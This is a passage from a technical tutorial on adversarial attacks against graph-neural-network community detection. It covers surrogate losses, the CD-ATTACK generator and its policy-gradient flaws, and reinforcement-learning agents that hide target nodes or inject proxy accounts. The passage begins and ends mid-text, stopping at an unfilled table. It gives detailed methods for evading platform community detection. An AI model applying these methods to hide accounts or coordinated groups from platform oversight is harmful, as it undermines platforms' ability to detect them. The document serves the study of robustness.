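where s lists the K expected community sizes and ‖s‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The last two terms form the collapse penalty. They cancel when all communities have the same size and reach √K − 1 when one community contains every node. (Tsitsulin and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but for the 16 communities they use, the formula reaches 3.)

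The penalty is there because training can get stuck with all nodes in one community. That grouping has a modularity of 0, which is far from the best, but moving out any single node of degree d lowers it to −d²/(2m²). For node f in the six-node graph, this is about −0.04. Only moving several nodes together improves the score, and gradient descent may never find such a move.

The table below compares the two losses on the original six-node graph with K = 2 and γ = 0.1. Lower totals are better.

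| Assignment | Cut term | Cut loss with penalty | −Q | DMoN loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two triangles | 0.143 | 0.143 | −0.357 | −0.357 |
| Every node half in each community | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost everything in one community | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.414 |

An even spread gains no modularity because every row of B sums to zero, so the collapse penalty can be mild. It only has to keep community sizes away from the extreme case, whereas the penalty used with the normalised cut has to outweigh a perfect score. A later extension, *Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* (2025), adds further terms but still relies mainly on the collapse penalty to balance sizes.

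A strong penalty can dominate training. Tsitsulin and colleagues trained MinCutPool, the method of Bianchi and colleagues, on Cora for 200 passes over the data. The penalty fell steadily, but the cut term ended up worse than random. DMoN found better groupings even by conductance, a cut-based measure, averaging 12.2% against MinCutPool's 23.3% (lower is better). MinCutPool failed to converge on two networks of Amazon products, which Tsitsulin and colleagues attribute to a few popular products with very many links. *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also reports that MinCutPool's cut term stayed flat during training and that the method sometimes produced a degenerate grouping.

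Bianchi and colleagues, by contrast, report that their method never produced degenerate solutions in practice. They attribute this partly to the supervised task the network is being trained for, which a useless grouping would also hurt. A surrogate detector has no such task, so it lacks that protection. MinCutPool's failures are a good reason to track the cut term and the penalty separately during training, since the total can fall while the grouping gets worse. They do not prove that Li and colleagues' surrogate fails too, because its penalty has a different scale and a weight of only 0.1.

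### Signs of a poor surrogate

An attack can succeed on the surrogate and fail on another detector, even if both detectors work perfectly. After both changes to the six-node graph, the normalised cut is lower with c on the right (0.212) than on the left (0.292), so it puts c on the right. The penalty for unequal sizes adds only 0.022 to the lower figure, which does not alter the result. Modularity is still higher with c on the left (0.204) than on the right (0.194). An attacker with a normalised-cut surrogate would therefore stop here and count c as hidden, while a detector that maximises modularity would still group c with a and b. If the platform may be using modularity, it makes sense to train DMoN as a second surrogate and look for changes that work on both. Li and colleagues tested their changed graphs on two other learned detectors, and Niu and colleagues tested theirs on two classical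 ones, Louvain and Leiden.

The surrogate may also be easier to disturb than the real detector. Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025), in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, compared six GNN-based detectors and found that DMoN in particular held up well under targeted and adversarial changes. They also found that robustness depends strongly on how distinct the graph's communities are, with more distinct communities leading to smaller losses in performance. High success on a fragile surrogate, or on a graph with weak communities, is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a sturdier detector.

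Empty or nearly empty communities are another sign of a poor detector. Manatova and colleagues found that MinCutPool and DiffPool, another method that learns to cluster nodes, often put all nodes into one or a few very large communities when the data were noisy. On a Facebook network, the score for how widely the targets were spread (M1) was often close to 0, while the score for how well they were mixed with other people (M2) was close to 1. By M2 alone, the targets looked almost perfectly hidden, but the detector had failed to find their community. Checking the community sizes and the modularity on the clean graph before any attack can reveal this problem. Neither Li and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues report these figures for their surrogate, so its quality as a detector is hard to judge.

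Finally, the results may depend on K, which the attacker has to guess. Suppose the tester asks for three communities in the original six-node graph. Among groupings that put each node wholly in one community, the best at γ = 0.1 is {a, b}, {c, d}, {e, f}, with a loss of 0.556. This grouping separates node c from a and b even though no links have been changed.

Li and colleagues use K = 10 for all four of their networks, which range from 5,206 to 20,814 nodes, and report no other value. The choice could matter most in their smaller transaction network, which has 5,206 users and 5,494 links, only 289 more than the minimum needed to connect all the users. A graph this sparse can be grouped in many different ways that cut few links. The tester can measure this effect by running the surrogate on the clean graph with several values of K and several random starting weights, and counting how often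 the targets end up in different communities.

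## Building a graph generator that respects a link budget

A surrogate can score any changed graph, but there are too many possible changes to score them all. The smaller coauthor network that Li and colleagues tested has 28,464 links, and there are about 10³⁸ ways to delete ten of them. They therefore train a second neural network, the generator, to choose the links. They call the combined system of generator and surrogate CD-ATTACK.

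The first half of the generator comes from *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), which introduced a model for predicting missing links. The model turns each node into a short random vector z, then computes a link probability for every pair of nodes from the inner product of their vectors. It treats each pair separately, so the number of links in its output isn't fixed. The coauthor network has about 14 million pairs of nodes, so a model that got one pair in 100,000 wrong would change about 140 links. Li and colleagues keep the part that produces the vectors and replace the part that produces the links.

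### Scoring each link

A two-layer GCN reads the graph and its features and gives each node i a list of means μᵢ and a list of standard deviations δᵢ. The generator then draws the node's latent vector from a Gaussian distribution:

zᵢ = μᵢ + δᵢ ⊙ ε,

where ε is a list of fresh random numbers from a standard normal distribution and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Since ε differs each time, the same input graph yields different scores on different runs.

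For a link between i and j, the generator appends each node's features to its latent vector and multiplies the two lists:

Eᵢⱼ = [zᵢ | xᵢ] ⊙ [zⱼ | xⱼ].

E has 321 entries when each author has 305 features and 16 latent numbers, the latent size that Kipf and Welling used. The product is the same in either node order, as an undirected link requires.

The multiplication also discards information. The coauthor features encode research keywords as zeros and ones, so their product shows which keywords two authors share but not which keywords only one of them has. In the six-node graph, where left nodes have the feature 0 and right nodes have 1, the product is 0 both for a link inside the left triangle and for the bridge. The generator can therefore distinguish these links only by their latent vectors.

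A small two-layer network turns E into a single score sᵢⱼ, and a softmax over all existing links turns the scores into keeping weights:

θᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(s).

The weights sum to 1 over the whole graph. A link with a low weight is a candidate for deletion.

### Drawing the links to keep

If the graph has m links and the budget is Δ, the generator draws m − Δ links to keep, without replacement. It picks one link at random according to the weights, removes it from the pool, rescales the remaining weights so that they again sum to 1, and repeats. It then deletes the Δ links left in the pool. The generator therefore always deletes exactly Δ links, even if fewer deletions would hide the targets.

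The two triangles show how a score becomes a deletion. Suppose the bridge c–d has a score of −2, the other six links have a score of 0, and Δ = 1, so the generator keeps six of the seven links. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135 and exp(0) is 1, the bridge's weight is 0.135/6.135, or 0.022, and each of the others has a weight of 0.163. The generator deletes the bridge only if all six draws miss it:

(6/6.135) × (5/5.135) × (4/4.135) × (3/3.135) × (2/2.135) × (1/1.135) ≈ 0.73.

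The generator deletes the bridge about 73% of the time and each of the other links about 4.5% of the time. If all the links had equal scores, it would delete each one 14% of the time.

Drawing the links to keep makes the generator sensitive to low scores even in a large graph. It deletes a link only if that link is never drawn, and a low score reduces the link's chance of being picked in each of thousands of draws. If one link in the coauthor network had a score of −2 and all the others had 0, a generator with a budget of ten would delete that link about 34% of the time, compared with 0.035% if all scores were equal.

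An implementation can avoid making 28,454 separate draws. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) describes an equivalent method, which adds independent Gumbel noise to each score and keeps the links with the highest totals. The generator therefore deletes the Δ links with the lowest totals.

### Deletions for large graphs, swaps for small ones

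On large graphs the generator only deletes links, so it needs one score per existing link, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to m. The larger coauthor network has 216 million unlinked pairs of nodes, so scoring every possible addition would take about 1,800 times as many evaluations as scoring every deletion.

On small graphs, the generator splits the budget in half, deleting Δ/2 links as before and adding Δ/2 new ones, so the total number of links stays the same. A second scoring network, with the same design but its own trained parameters, gives each unlinked pair of nodes an adding weight ψᵢⱼ, and the generator draws the new links using these weights. Li and colleagues give no graph size at which to switch between the two modes.

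The choice of mode decides which attacks are possible. In the six-node graph, the small-graph mode can find the two changes that moved node c (adding c–e and deleting a–c) among the 7 × 8 = 56 graphs available at Δ = 2. The deletion-only mode cannot, because it never adds links. The even split between additions and deletions also rules out some attacks, since the best use of ten changes might be nine additions and one deletion. A weak result in either mode may therefore be due more to the limits on permitted changes than to the detector's strength.

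The generator's mask limits the deletion network to existing links and the addition network to absent ones. A tester can extend this approach to other strict limits. For example, the generator can copy a link that the attacker does not control directly to the output, without including it in the draw. Caps on the number of changes per node are harder to add, because whether a deletion is allowed depends on which others have been chosen, and this generator selects its deletions only at the end.

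### The hiding loss

The generator needs a number that says how well a changed graph hides the targets. Li and colleagues use

L_hide = min KL(Cᵢ ‖ Cⱼ), over all pairs of different targets i and j.

Here Cᵢ is the surrogate's list of community probabilities for node i, and KL is the same divergence as in the perturbation loss. The loss is the distance between the two targets that the surrogate finds most alike, and the generator tries to increase it. (The published formula does not exclude i = j, but an implementation must, since the distance from a node to itself is always 0.)

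This works well with two targets. Suppose there are two communities, and the surrogate gives one target the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.8, 0.2). It places both in the first community, and the loss is 0.04. If a link change shifts the second target's probabilities to (0.2, 0.8), the loss rises to 1.15.

Two communities cannot separate three targets, so adding a third target means two must share a community. If the third target has the probabilities (0.85, 0.15), the loss falls to 0.01, although the first two targets are as well separated as before.

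The main tests used 100 targets and ten communities. Even if the targets are spread equally, each community contains ten of them, so 450 of the 4,950 pairs still share a community. If the surrogate assigned each node to a single community with certainty, L_hide would be 0 for every possible graph and the generator would learn nothing from it. Training on this loss therefore depends on the surrogate splitting some nodes' probability between communities. The loss can then rise because two targets in the same community have slightly different probabilities, which does not hide either one, and it can stay flat while dozens of other targets move to new communities.

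An average over all pairs would avoid this, because separating any pair would improve the average, but Niu and colleagues kept the minimum in 2025. The loss works best for target sets no larger than the number of communities. With more targets, a rising L_hide is evidence of hiding only if the community assignments confirm it.

### The training loss and its signs

The full loss for the generator is

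L_g = L_prior + (λ₁ L_hide + λ₂ L_perturb) × ( Σ log θᵢⱼ + Σ log ψᵢⱼ ).

The first sum runs over the links the generator kept, and the second over the links it added. The deletion-only mode has no second sum.

L_prior comes from the variational graph auto-encoder. It is the KL divergence between each node's Gaussian and a standard normal distribution, which for every latent number adds

½ (μ² + δ² − 1 − ln δ²).

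L_prior is 0 when μ = 0 and δ = 1 and grows as μ and δ move away from those values. Kipf and Welling balance it with a reconstruction term, which rewards latent vectors that let the model rebuild the graph. CD-ATTACK has no such term because an attacker does not want the original graph back. Only the bracket with L_hide and L_perturb trains the latent vectors to carry information. If that signal is weak, L_prior can turn the vectors into pure noise, and the scores then depend on the features alone.

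The bracket scores the graph just drawn, and a lower score is better. λ₁ is negative, so better hiding lowers the score. λ₂ must be positive for the loss to discourage drift, although Li and colleagues state the sign only for λ₁. Training reduces L_g by raising the log weights of the drawn links when the score is negative, which makes similar draws more likely, and by lowering them when the score is positive.

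The sizes of the two weights matter as much as their signs, because L_hide is the distance between a single pair of nodes, while L_perturb adds up the drift of every node, and even the smaller coauthor network has 5,304. With λ₁ = −1 and λ₂ = 1, L_perturb would probably outweigh L_hide, and the generator would learn to delete whichever links mattered least. The paper doesn't give values for either weight, so readers can't reproduce the balance from it alone. The code release, *CD ATTACK*, has adjustable settings and by default runs on the coauthor data with a fixed set of targets.

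### Why the generator needs a policy gradient

Neural networks normally learn by computing how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. This fails at the step where the generator samples a graph, because each link is either present or absent. A slight change in a link's score usually leaves the sampled graph, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

A policy gradient avoids the problem by adjusting the probability of each draw instead of the drawn graph. The expected cost is the sum, over all graphs the generator could draw, of each graph's probability p times its cost F. Because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

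∇ E[F] = Σ F ∇p = Σ p F ∇log p = E[ F ∇log p ].

The last expression is an average over draws, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing a graph, computing its cost with the surrogate and multiplying that cost by the gradient of the draw's log-probability. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) calls this the score-function estimator and notes that it works with any cost one can evaluate, including costs that have no gradient. The attacker doesn't need this estimator for the latent vectors, because ordinary gradients pass through μ + δ ⊙ ε.

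Gradient estimates made this way are noisy. A standard remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the cost before multiplying it by ∇log p. The average gradient stays the same because ∇log p averages to zero over all draws, but the individual estimates vary much less. Li and colleagues describe their system as an actor-critic method, a type of reinforcement learning in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them. In many such methods, the critic predicts the expected cost, and this prediction serves as the baseline. CD-ATTACK's surrogate only computes the cost of the graph just drawn, and the published loss subtracts no baseline.

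### The published loss does not match the draw

The derivation requires the logarithm of the draw's actual probability. The published loss uses the sum of the logarithms of the softmax weights, which is the logarithm of their product. This would be correct if each draw put its link back in the pool. In a draw without replacement, the weights grow as the pool shrinks, and Kool and colleagues give the probability of an ordered draw as

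p = Π θₖ / (1 − sum of the weights already drawn).

The probability of a set of links, regardless of order, is the sum of the probabilities of drawing them in each order the generator could have used. Six links can be drawn in 720 orders.

| Deleted link | Actual probability | Product of the six kept weights | Product, rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge c–d | 0.727 | 0.0000187 | 0.552 |
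| One particular other link | 0.045 | 0.0000025 | 0.075 |

The products are tiny because they leave out the growing weights and the many possible orders. This omission affects the gradient of their logarithm because the missing factor isn't constant. It is about 39,000 when the generator deletes the bridge and about 18,000 when it deletes another link, and both figures change with the scores. Even after rescaling, the products don't match how the generator chooses links. The gap is wider in the coauthor network, where the generator has a 34% chance of deleting the link with a score of −2, but the rescaled products would put that chance at only 0.26%.

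The mismatch can reverse the learning signal. Suppose deleting the bridge is slightly better for the attacker, with a loss of −1.1 compared with −1.0 for deleting any other link. Suppose also, for simplicity, that training adjusts the bridge's score directly. Training subtracts the gradient, so a positive average gradient correctly lowers the score and makes the deletion more likely.

| Method | Average gradient | Standard deviation of one estimate |
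|---|---|---|
| Actual probability, no baseline | 0.022 | 0.51 |
| Actual probability, average cost as baseline | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Published sum, no baseline | −0.131 | 0.45 |
| Published sum, average cost as baseline | 0.020 | 0.026 |

With the actual probability and no baseline, the gradient estimate is correct on average, but the noise in a single draw is 23 times larger than the signal. It would take an average over more than 500 draws to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Using the average cost as a baseline does this with one draw. Without a baseline, the published sum gives a gradient that has the wrong sign on average, so training would raise the bridge's score and make the better deletion less likely. In this example, a baseline also removes most of that error.

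The wrong sign arises because the gradient of the published sum does not average to zero. For each link, that gradient is

(1 if the generator kept the link, otherwise 0) − (m − Δ) θ.

When the cost is negative, the imbalance pushes all the scores towards equality, whether or not the deletions helped. When the cost is positive, it pushes them further apart. In a large graph, this effect can outweigh the useful signal. If one link in the coauthor network has a score of 2 and the rest have 0, its gradient is −6.4 when the generator keeps it and −7.4 when the generator deletes it. Only the difference of 1 depends on the draw. The published sum has 28,454 terms of this type, all multiplied by the same cost, so a bad draw affects every term.

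The loss also adds noise to the gradient estimate. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that if a loss is a sum of D terms, the variance of the estimate can grow with D². The perturbation loss sums one term per node, and most nodes are far from any given link.

A baseline can make a large difference even on a much smaller problem. In *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling*, Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2024) trained networks to classify images from 30 selected pixels, using the exact log-probability of each selection. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 62.7% with the plain estimator and 92.1% when each of five draws used the average cost of the other four as its baseline. CD-ATTACK selects tens of thousands of links, so it needs a baseline more than these networks did.

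CD-ATTACK may still learn despite these problems. Li and colleagues report that it did better than simple rules, and an implementation may differ from the printed formula. A tester who reuses the method should check which log-probability the code computes. The paper doesn't compare the trained generator with an untrained one, so it would also help to run an untrained generator with the same number of draws and let the surrogate pick its best graph. If the trained generator does no better, its success comes from trying many graphs rather than from learning which links to cut.

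The simplest repair is to use the probability of the ordered draw, which only requires dividing each drawn item's weight by the total weight still in the pool. Another is to draw the Δ deleted links directly, which reduces the sum from 28,454 terms to ten, although a link then needs a much more extreme score to stand out. Wijk and colleagues select each item independently with its own probability, condition on selecting exactly k items, and compute the resulting correction efficiently. *SIMPLE* (2022) also draws subsets of an exact size but estimates the gradient from each item's overall probability of selection. It needs the gradient of the objective with respect to each item, which a GNN surrogate can supply if it accepts fractional links.

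### Training in rounds

After the surrogate's initial training, Li and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. The generator draws latent vectors, scores the links and produces a changed graph G′ within the budget.
2. The surrogate groups the nodes of both G and G′, which gives its own clustering loss.
3. The surrogate's outputs give L_perturb, by comparing the two graphs, and L_hide, from the targets' community probabilities.
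4. The generator takes one gradient step to reduce L_g.
5. The surrogate takes one gradient step to reduce its clustering loss.

The rounds continue until a deadline, and the output is a changed graph. According to the paper's text, the costs come from the surrogate's optimum, but step 5 moves the surrogate only slightly towards it. The same graph can therefore have a different cost a few rounds later. This adds to the noise and makes the cost a poor measure of progress, because a drop may come from a change in the surrogate rather than a better attack.

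The procedure does not keep the best graph found so far, and because every draw is random, the last graph may well be worse than an earlier one. A tester can draw many graphs from the trained generator and keep the one with the lowest cost, but should then give competing methods the same number of attempts. Results should also cover several training runs. Li and colleagues averaged results over five runs but did not report how much they varied.

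The alternation resembles training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce data that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real examples. But CD-ATTACK's two networks do not have opposite objectives. The surrogate is trained to find good communities in both graphs, which only sometimes makes hiding harder.

### Checking the budget afterwards

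*GraphAttacker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a GAN to attack node classification, graph classification and link prediction. Its generator starts with a two-layer GCN, then rebuilds the target's whole neighbourhood. It gives every pair of nodes a value between 0 and 1 and turns values above 0.5 into links. One discriminator learns to tell rebuilt neighbourhoods from originals, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. The other, which is the victim model or a stand-in for it, pushes the generator towards output that causes wrong predictions.

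This design needs no policy gradient because the generator learns from the second discriminator using fractional link values, which gradients can pass through. It then rounds these values to produce the final graph. The weakness is that the fractional graph may fool the victim model when the rounded one does not.

Chen and colleagues check the budget only after each graph is complete, along with the degree distribution and a measure of node similarity, and reject graphs that fail. They considered adding a penalty to the loss instead, but noted that it could only guide the generator, not guarantee a permitted graph. Rebuilding a graph to make only a few changes requires high accuracy. A neighbourhood of 50 nodes has 1,225 pairs, so staying within five changes means reproducing 99.6% of them correctly. Checking constraints afterwards makes it easy to swap one for another, whereas CD-ATTACK's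 sampling is tied to a fixed number of links.

Checking graphs after generating them also changes how to interpret a success rate. Chen and colleagues generate 20 graphs for each target and count the attack as successful if at least one works. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed 88% of the time. Comparing that rate with the rate for a method that gets one attempt per target would mostly measure the difference in the number of attempts.

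In 2025, Niu and colleagues replaced the entire 2020 generator, including its random draw and policy gradient, with a trainable mask over possible link changes. They used a reinforcement-learning version of CD-ATTACK only as a baseline.

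## Other ways to choose links: step-by-step agents and trained edit masks

The 2020 generator samples all its changes at once, so a single loss has to train thousands of choices together. An attacker can avoid this by changing one link at a time and rechecking the graph before the next change, as reinforcement learning agents do. Another option is to drop the random sampling and use gradients to adjust a score for every possible change.

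### An agent that changes one link at a time

The later agents are modeled on RL-S2V, from 2018. Dai and colleagues describe an attack as a series of states, actions and rewards. The state is the graph as changed so far, together with the target node. An action adds or deletes one link. The attack ends after m actions, and the agent receives +1 if the victim misclassifies the target and −1 otherwise. All earlier rewards are zero. If the attacker can see the victim's confidence, the victim's loss can replace the +1 and −1. An agent that needs fewer than m changes can use its remaining actions on dummy links, which have no effect.

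Scoring every possible link before each action would take too long, so RL-S2V picks the two ends of the link separately. In the smaller coauthor network, this takes about 10,600 scores instead of 14 million. Two functions supply the scores:

Q₁(s, i) = maxⱼ Q₂(s, i, j)

Q₂(s, i, j) = r + maxᵢ′ Q₁(s′, i′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state after changing the link between i and j, and r is the reward for that change. Q₂ estimates the final reward if the agent changes this link and then acts as well as it can. Q₁ gives the highest such estimate for each possible first node. This method, called Q-learning, trains the two functions until both equations hold as closely as possible.

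Suppose that in the six-node graph a classifier changes node c's label only after the attacker has added c–e and deleted a–c. Adding c–e alone earns no reward. But deleting a–c from the resulting state earns +1, so the second equation also gives the addition a value of 1. The agent can therefore learn to make a change that has no immediate visible effect. But it first has to find a sequence that works, because if every sequence it tries ends in −1, it learns nothing about which came closest.

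Both functions read the graph through a GNN called structure2vec. Each node's representation starts at zero, and every round replaces it with

μᵥ = ReLU( W xᵥ + W′ Σ μᵤ ),

where the sum runs over v's neighbours u. Q₁ combines the representation of a candidate node with a summary of the target and its surroundings, and Q₂ also takes in the other end of the link. The same two functions serve all m steps.

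Dai and colleagues train one agent on many attacks instead of fitting a new one to each. In their graph-classification test, the agent trained on 1,500 random graphs, then lowered the victim's accuracy on 150 others without querying it. In node classification, they let the agent delete only one link, within two steps of the target node. An exhaustive search can try every such deletion, and they ran one as a check. A learned agent is useful in this setting mainly when the attacker cannot query the victim about the new target.

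### Rewards for hiding one node

Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei (2024), in *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search*, apply the same approach to moving a single node out of its community. Their DRL-Agent changes only that node's links, so each action requires choosing one other node. The agent may delete links to members of the node's community and add links to outsiders. It may not delete links to outsiders or add links to members, because either change would tie the node more closely to its community. In the six-node graph, the four permitted changes for node c are deleting its links to a and b and adding links to e and f.

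Bernini and colleagues measure the similarity between the target's old and new communities, which has to be at most τ, by the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, 2|C ∩ C′| / (|C| + |C′|). After each change the agent receives

r = h − λ( ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ ), with ℓ = α(1 − NMI) + (1 − α)J.

The term h is 1 if the target is hidden and 0 otherwise, and ℓ measures drift. NMI (normalised mutual information) compares the original and current groupings of all nodes and equals 1 when they are identical. J is the Jaccard distance between the two graphs, which is the number of changed links divided by the number of links that appear in either graph.

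Suppose α is 0.5 and the detector moves c to the right-hand group only after both changes. Adding c–e changes one of eight links and leaves the communities unchanged, so ℓ rises from 0 to 0.063 and the reward is −0.063λ. Deleting a–c raises J to 0.25 and lowers NMI to 0.479, so ℓ rises to 0.386 and the reward is 1 − 0.323λ. The total is 1 − 0.386λ. The intermediate values of ℓ cancel, so the total penalty depends only on the final graph if the attack stops once the target is hidden and later rewards are not discounted.

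Most of the penalty in this example comes from moving c to a different group, which was the aim of the attack. In a large graph, one node's move barely affects NMI, so the term mainly discourages changes that disturb other people's communities. But the reward does not measure progress before the target is hidden, so a change that brings c halfway out of its community earns the same as a useless one with equal drift.

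DRL-Agent learns with an actor-critic method. The actor, a network with one graph-convolution layer and three hidden layers, gives each permitted node a probability. The critic has a similar design and predicts the reward still to come from a given state. Training compares each action's outcome with that prediction:

advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic's prediction and γ is a discount on later rewards. V(s) is the baseline that the published loss of the 2020 generator lacks. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely, even if their reward is negative.

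The agent can reach very few of the 2 to the power n² states that Bernini and colleagues give as the worst case for n nodes. A state space that large would rule out training on all but tiny graphs. In *words*, their 112-node training network, up to four changes to one node's links can produce at most about 6.2 million graphs, against a worst case of roughly 10³⁷⁷⁶.

They trained the agent only on *words*, with one detector, and then used it on four other networks of up to 6,386 nodes and with two other detectors. This is possible because the actor applies the same weights to every node. The agent may have learned little, though. For graphs without features, Bernini and colleagues suggest node2vec, which turns each node's surroundings into a list of numbers. These numbers have no fixed meaning across graphs, so weights that work for one graph may not work for another.

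Training requires the whole graph and a detector that the attacker can run repeatedly. A platform that offers its users a way to opt out of community detection has both. Without the platform's help, users would have to scrape the network around them from the web and look for indirect signs of success, such as no longer receiving advertisements aimed at the group. Each check could take days, which makes trial and error impractical.

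### Extra accounts and overlapping communities

Many detectors allow a person to belong to several communities. In *Evading Overlapping Community Detection via Proxy Node Injection*, Loi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) let the target create extra nodes, such as new accounts in a social network. They train an agent to control the links of both the target and these proxies. Every proxy starts with a link to the target, and each pair of proxies has a 50% chance of starting with a link.

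When each node can have only one community, attaching the proxies is often enough to hide the target, because they form a dense new group around it and can pull it out of its old one. On most of the networks Loi and colleagues tried, this alone did about as well as DRL-Agent. It fails with overlapping communities, because the target can join the proxies' group and also remain in the old one. Loi and colleagues therefore count the target as hidden only if every community it now belongs to has a similarity of at most τ with its original community.

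A target also counts as hidden if the detector places it in no community. The agent might therefore succeed by deleting all of the target's links, and a tester should report such cases separately.

The reward differs from DRL-Agent's in a useful way:

r = h + 0.1 × (old similarity − new similarity) / old similarity.

The two similarities here are the highest between the original community and any of the target's communities, one measured before the change and one after. Reducing the similarity from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.025 even though the target is not yet hidden, so the agent can distinguish a promising change from a useless one. The reward has no penalty for drift, so only the budget limits the damage to the rest of the graph.

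The budget does not cover the proxies' starting links either. Six proxies start with six links to the target and an average of 7.5 among themselves, so the graph gains an average of 13.5 links before the agent makes its first change. Loi and colleagues give their baselines proxies too, so the comparison within their paper is fair. A comparison with an attack that has no proxies should count both these links and the new accounts.

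At each step, the agent chooses which of its nodes will act and then which link of that node to change. A four-layer GCN reads the graph, and a recurrent network keeps a summary of the attack so far. Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can shift the agent's behaviour. The training objective stops rewarding an update once the probability of a choice has changed by more than 10%. Loi and colleagues apply this limit separately to the choice of node and the choice of link.

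The agent trains for 5,000 attacks and runs the detector after every change, so a budget of six changes means up to 30,000 runs. Loi and colleagues could not finish even preliminary tests with overlapping detectors on a Facebook network of 6,386 nodes in a reasonable time. They suggest replacing the detector with a faster surrogate in future work, as CD-ATTACK already does.

### Action masking

For each node it controls, the proxy agent scores two options for every other node, adding a link to it and deleting the link to it. Only one is valid, depending on whether the link exists. Node c in the six-node graph has ten options. The five valid ones are deleting its links to a, b and d and adding links to e and f. Without further rules, an untrained agent would waste half its moves on invalid options.

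Dai and colleagues suggest that the victim can ignore an invalid change, in which case the agent has to learn the rules from its failures. Action masking instead sets the score of every invalid option to minus infinity before turning scores into probabilities, so that the option's probability becomes zero. Loi and colleagues add that masking reduces the noise in training.

The agent computes a new mask after every change, so it can enforce limits that depend on earlier choices, such as a cap on changes per node, which is hard to add to the 2020 generator. Once a node reaches its cap, the next mask blocks further changes to that node.

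Masks can also make an agent look more effective than it is. DRL-Agent can only delete inside links or add outside links, while the random baseline in the same paper picks from all nodes. Some of the agent's lead may therefore come from the mask rather than from training. Comparing the agent with a random baseline under the same mask would show how much training adds.

### From single gradients to a trained mask

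An agent learns the effect of a change by making it, but an attacker with a model that accepts fractional links can estimate the effect of every possible change with one gradient calculation. GradArgmax, a white-box attack by Dai and colleagues, uses this method to compute how slightly strengthening or weakening each link would affect the victim's loss. It then repeatedly makes the change with the largest gradient, adding a link if the gradient is positive and deleting one if it is negative.

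A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, but an attacker has to add or remove a whole link. In the six-node graph, with plain averaging, the slope for adding c–e is 0.188, while the actual increase at c is 0.15. For deleting a–c, the slope is 0.063 and the actual increase is 0.083. If a node averages k values including its own, the slope overstates the effect of a new neighbour by a factor of (k + 1)/k and gives only (k − 1)/k of the effect of a deletion. Ranking changes by their slopes therefore favours additions, most of all at nodes with few links. GradArgmax also considers every pair of nodes, so its computation grows with the square of the number of nodes.

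Niu and colleagues restrict the candidates to links near the targets and take many gradient steps instead of one. Their 2025 version of CD-ATTACK gives every candidate change a trainable priority between 0 and 1, and these priorities form the edit mask. In each round:

1. The attack selects the candidates with the highest priorities, as many as the budget permits. It can also draw them at random, with the priorities as weights.
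2. An indicator vector sets the direction of each change, with +1 for a link that is absent and −1 for one that exists. Adding this number to the link's entry in the adjacency matrix turns 0 into 1 or 1 into 0, so every selected change is valid.
3. The surrogate groups the nodes of the changed graph, and the hiding loss measures how far apart the two most similar targets are.
4. Each priority moves up or down by a fixed step, according to the sign of its gradient.

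The mask can only include candidates within the permitted neighbourhood, and the selection never exceeds the budget. Training does not have to compute the probability of a random draw.

The mask can be very small, but the surrogate still has to process the whole graph in every round. Niu and colleagues report the same scores in their main comparison as they later list for one-step neighbourhoods. With a one-step neighbourhood, the mask contains only deletions if every change has to touch the target.

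Using only the sign of each gradient keeps training going when gradients are tiny, but it discards their size, which indicates how much each change would help. The table shows one update with a step of 0.1 for three made-up candidates. A negative gradient means the change would lower the attacker's loss.

| Candidate | Starting priority | Gradient | After an ordinary gradient step | After a sign step |
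|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | −5.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.55 | −0.1 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.52 | +0.2 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

With a budget of one, the ordinary step selects P, whose gradient is 50 times larger, but the sign step selects Q. If both gradients stay negative, the sign step raises P and Q at the same speed, so Q stays higher. The starting values then determine which helpful changes the attack uses. Niu and colleagues say the gradient precisely identifies the most influential links, but the sign step mainly uses it to separate helpful changes from harmful ones. A tester can check how much the starting values matter by repeating the attack from several random starts.

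The hiding loss is also limited because it depends only on the most similar pair of targets in each round. With 100 targets, most candidates are too far from that pair to affect it, so their gradient is zero. Their priorities can change only when a nearby target becomes part of the most similar pair.

### A mask that works without the detector's gradient

A real detector such as Louvain provides no gradient, so Silvestri and colleagues keep the detector but get the gradient from a rule of thumb. Their method, ∇-CMH, hides one node by training a vector p̂ with a number between −1 and 1 for every node in the graph. Values of at least 0.5 become +1, values of −0.5 or below become −1, and the others become 0. The method adds the result to the target node's row of the adjacency matrix, then raises any value below 0 to 0 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. A +1 therefore adds a link if there isn't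 one already, and a −1 deletes a link if there is one.

The rule of thumb is a list of promising actions, Ã. To build it, the method gives each node v an importance Sᵥ between 0 and 1, based on how it ranks by number of links, by how often it lies on shortest paths between others, and by its links inside and outside its community. It then sets

Ãᵥ = ½(1 − Sᵥ) if v is in the target's community, and ½(1 + Sᵥ) if it is not.

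Training minimises

‖Ã − (A + p̂)‖² + λ‖p̂‖,

where A is the target's row and λ sets the price of changing it. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient at each step, but lowering the loss requires subtracting it.)

This loss is simple enough to solve by hand. It is lowest when p̂ equals Ã − A, shrunk by a factor that is the same for all nodes and gets smaller as λ grows. Before shrinking, the values fall into four ranges:

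| Node | Already linked to the target? | Value of Ã − A | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
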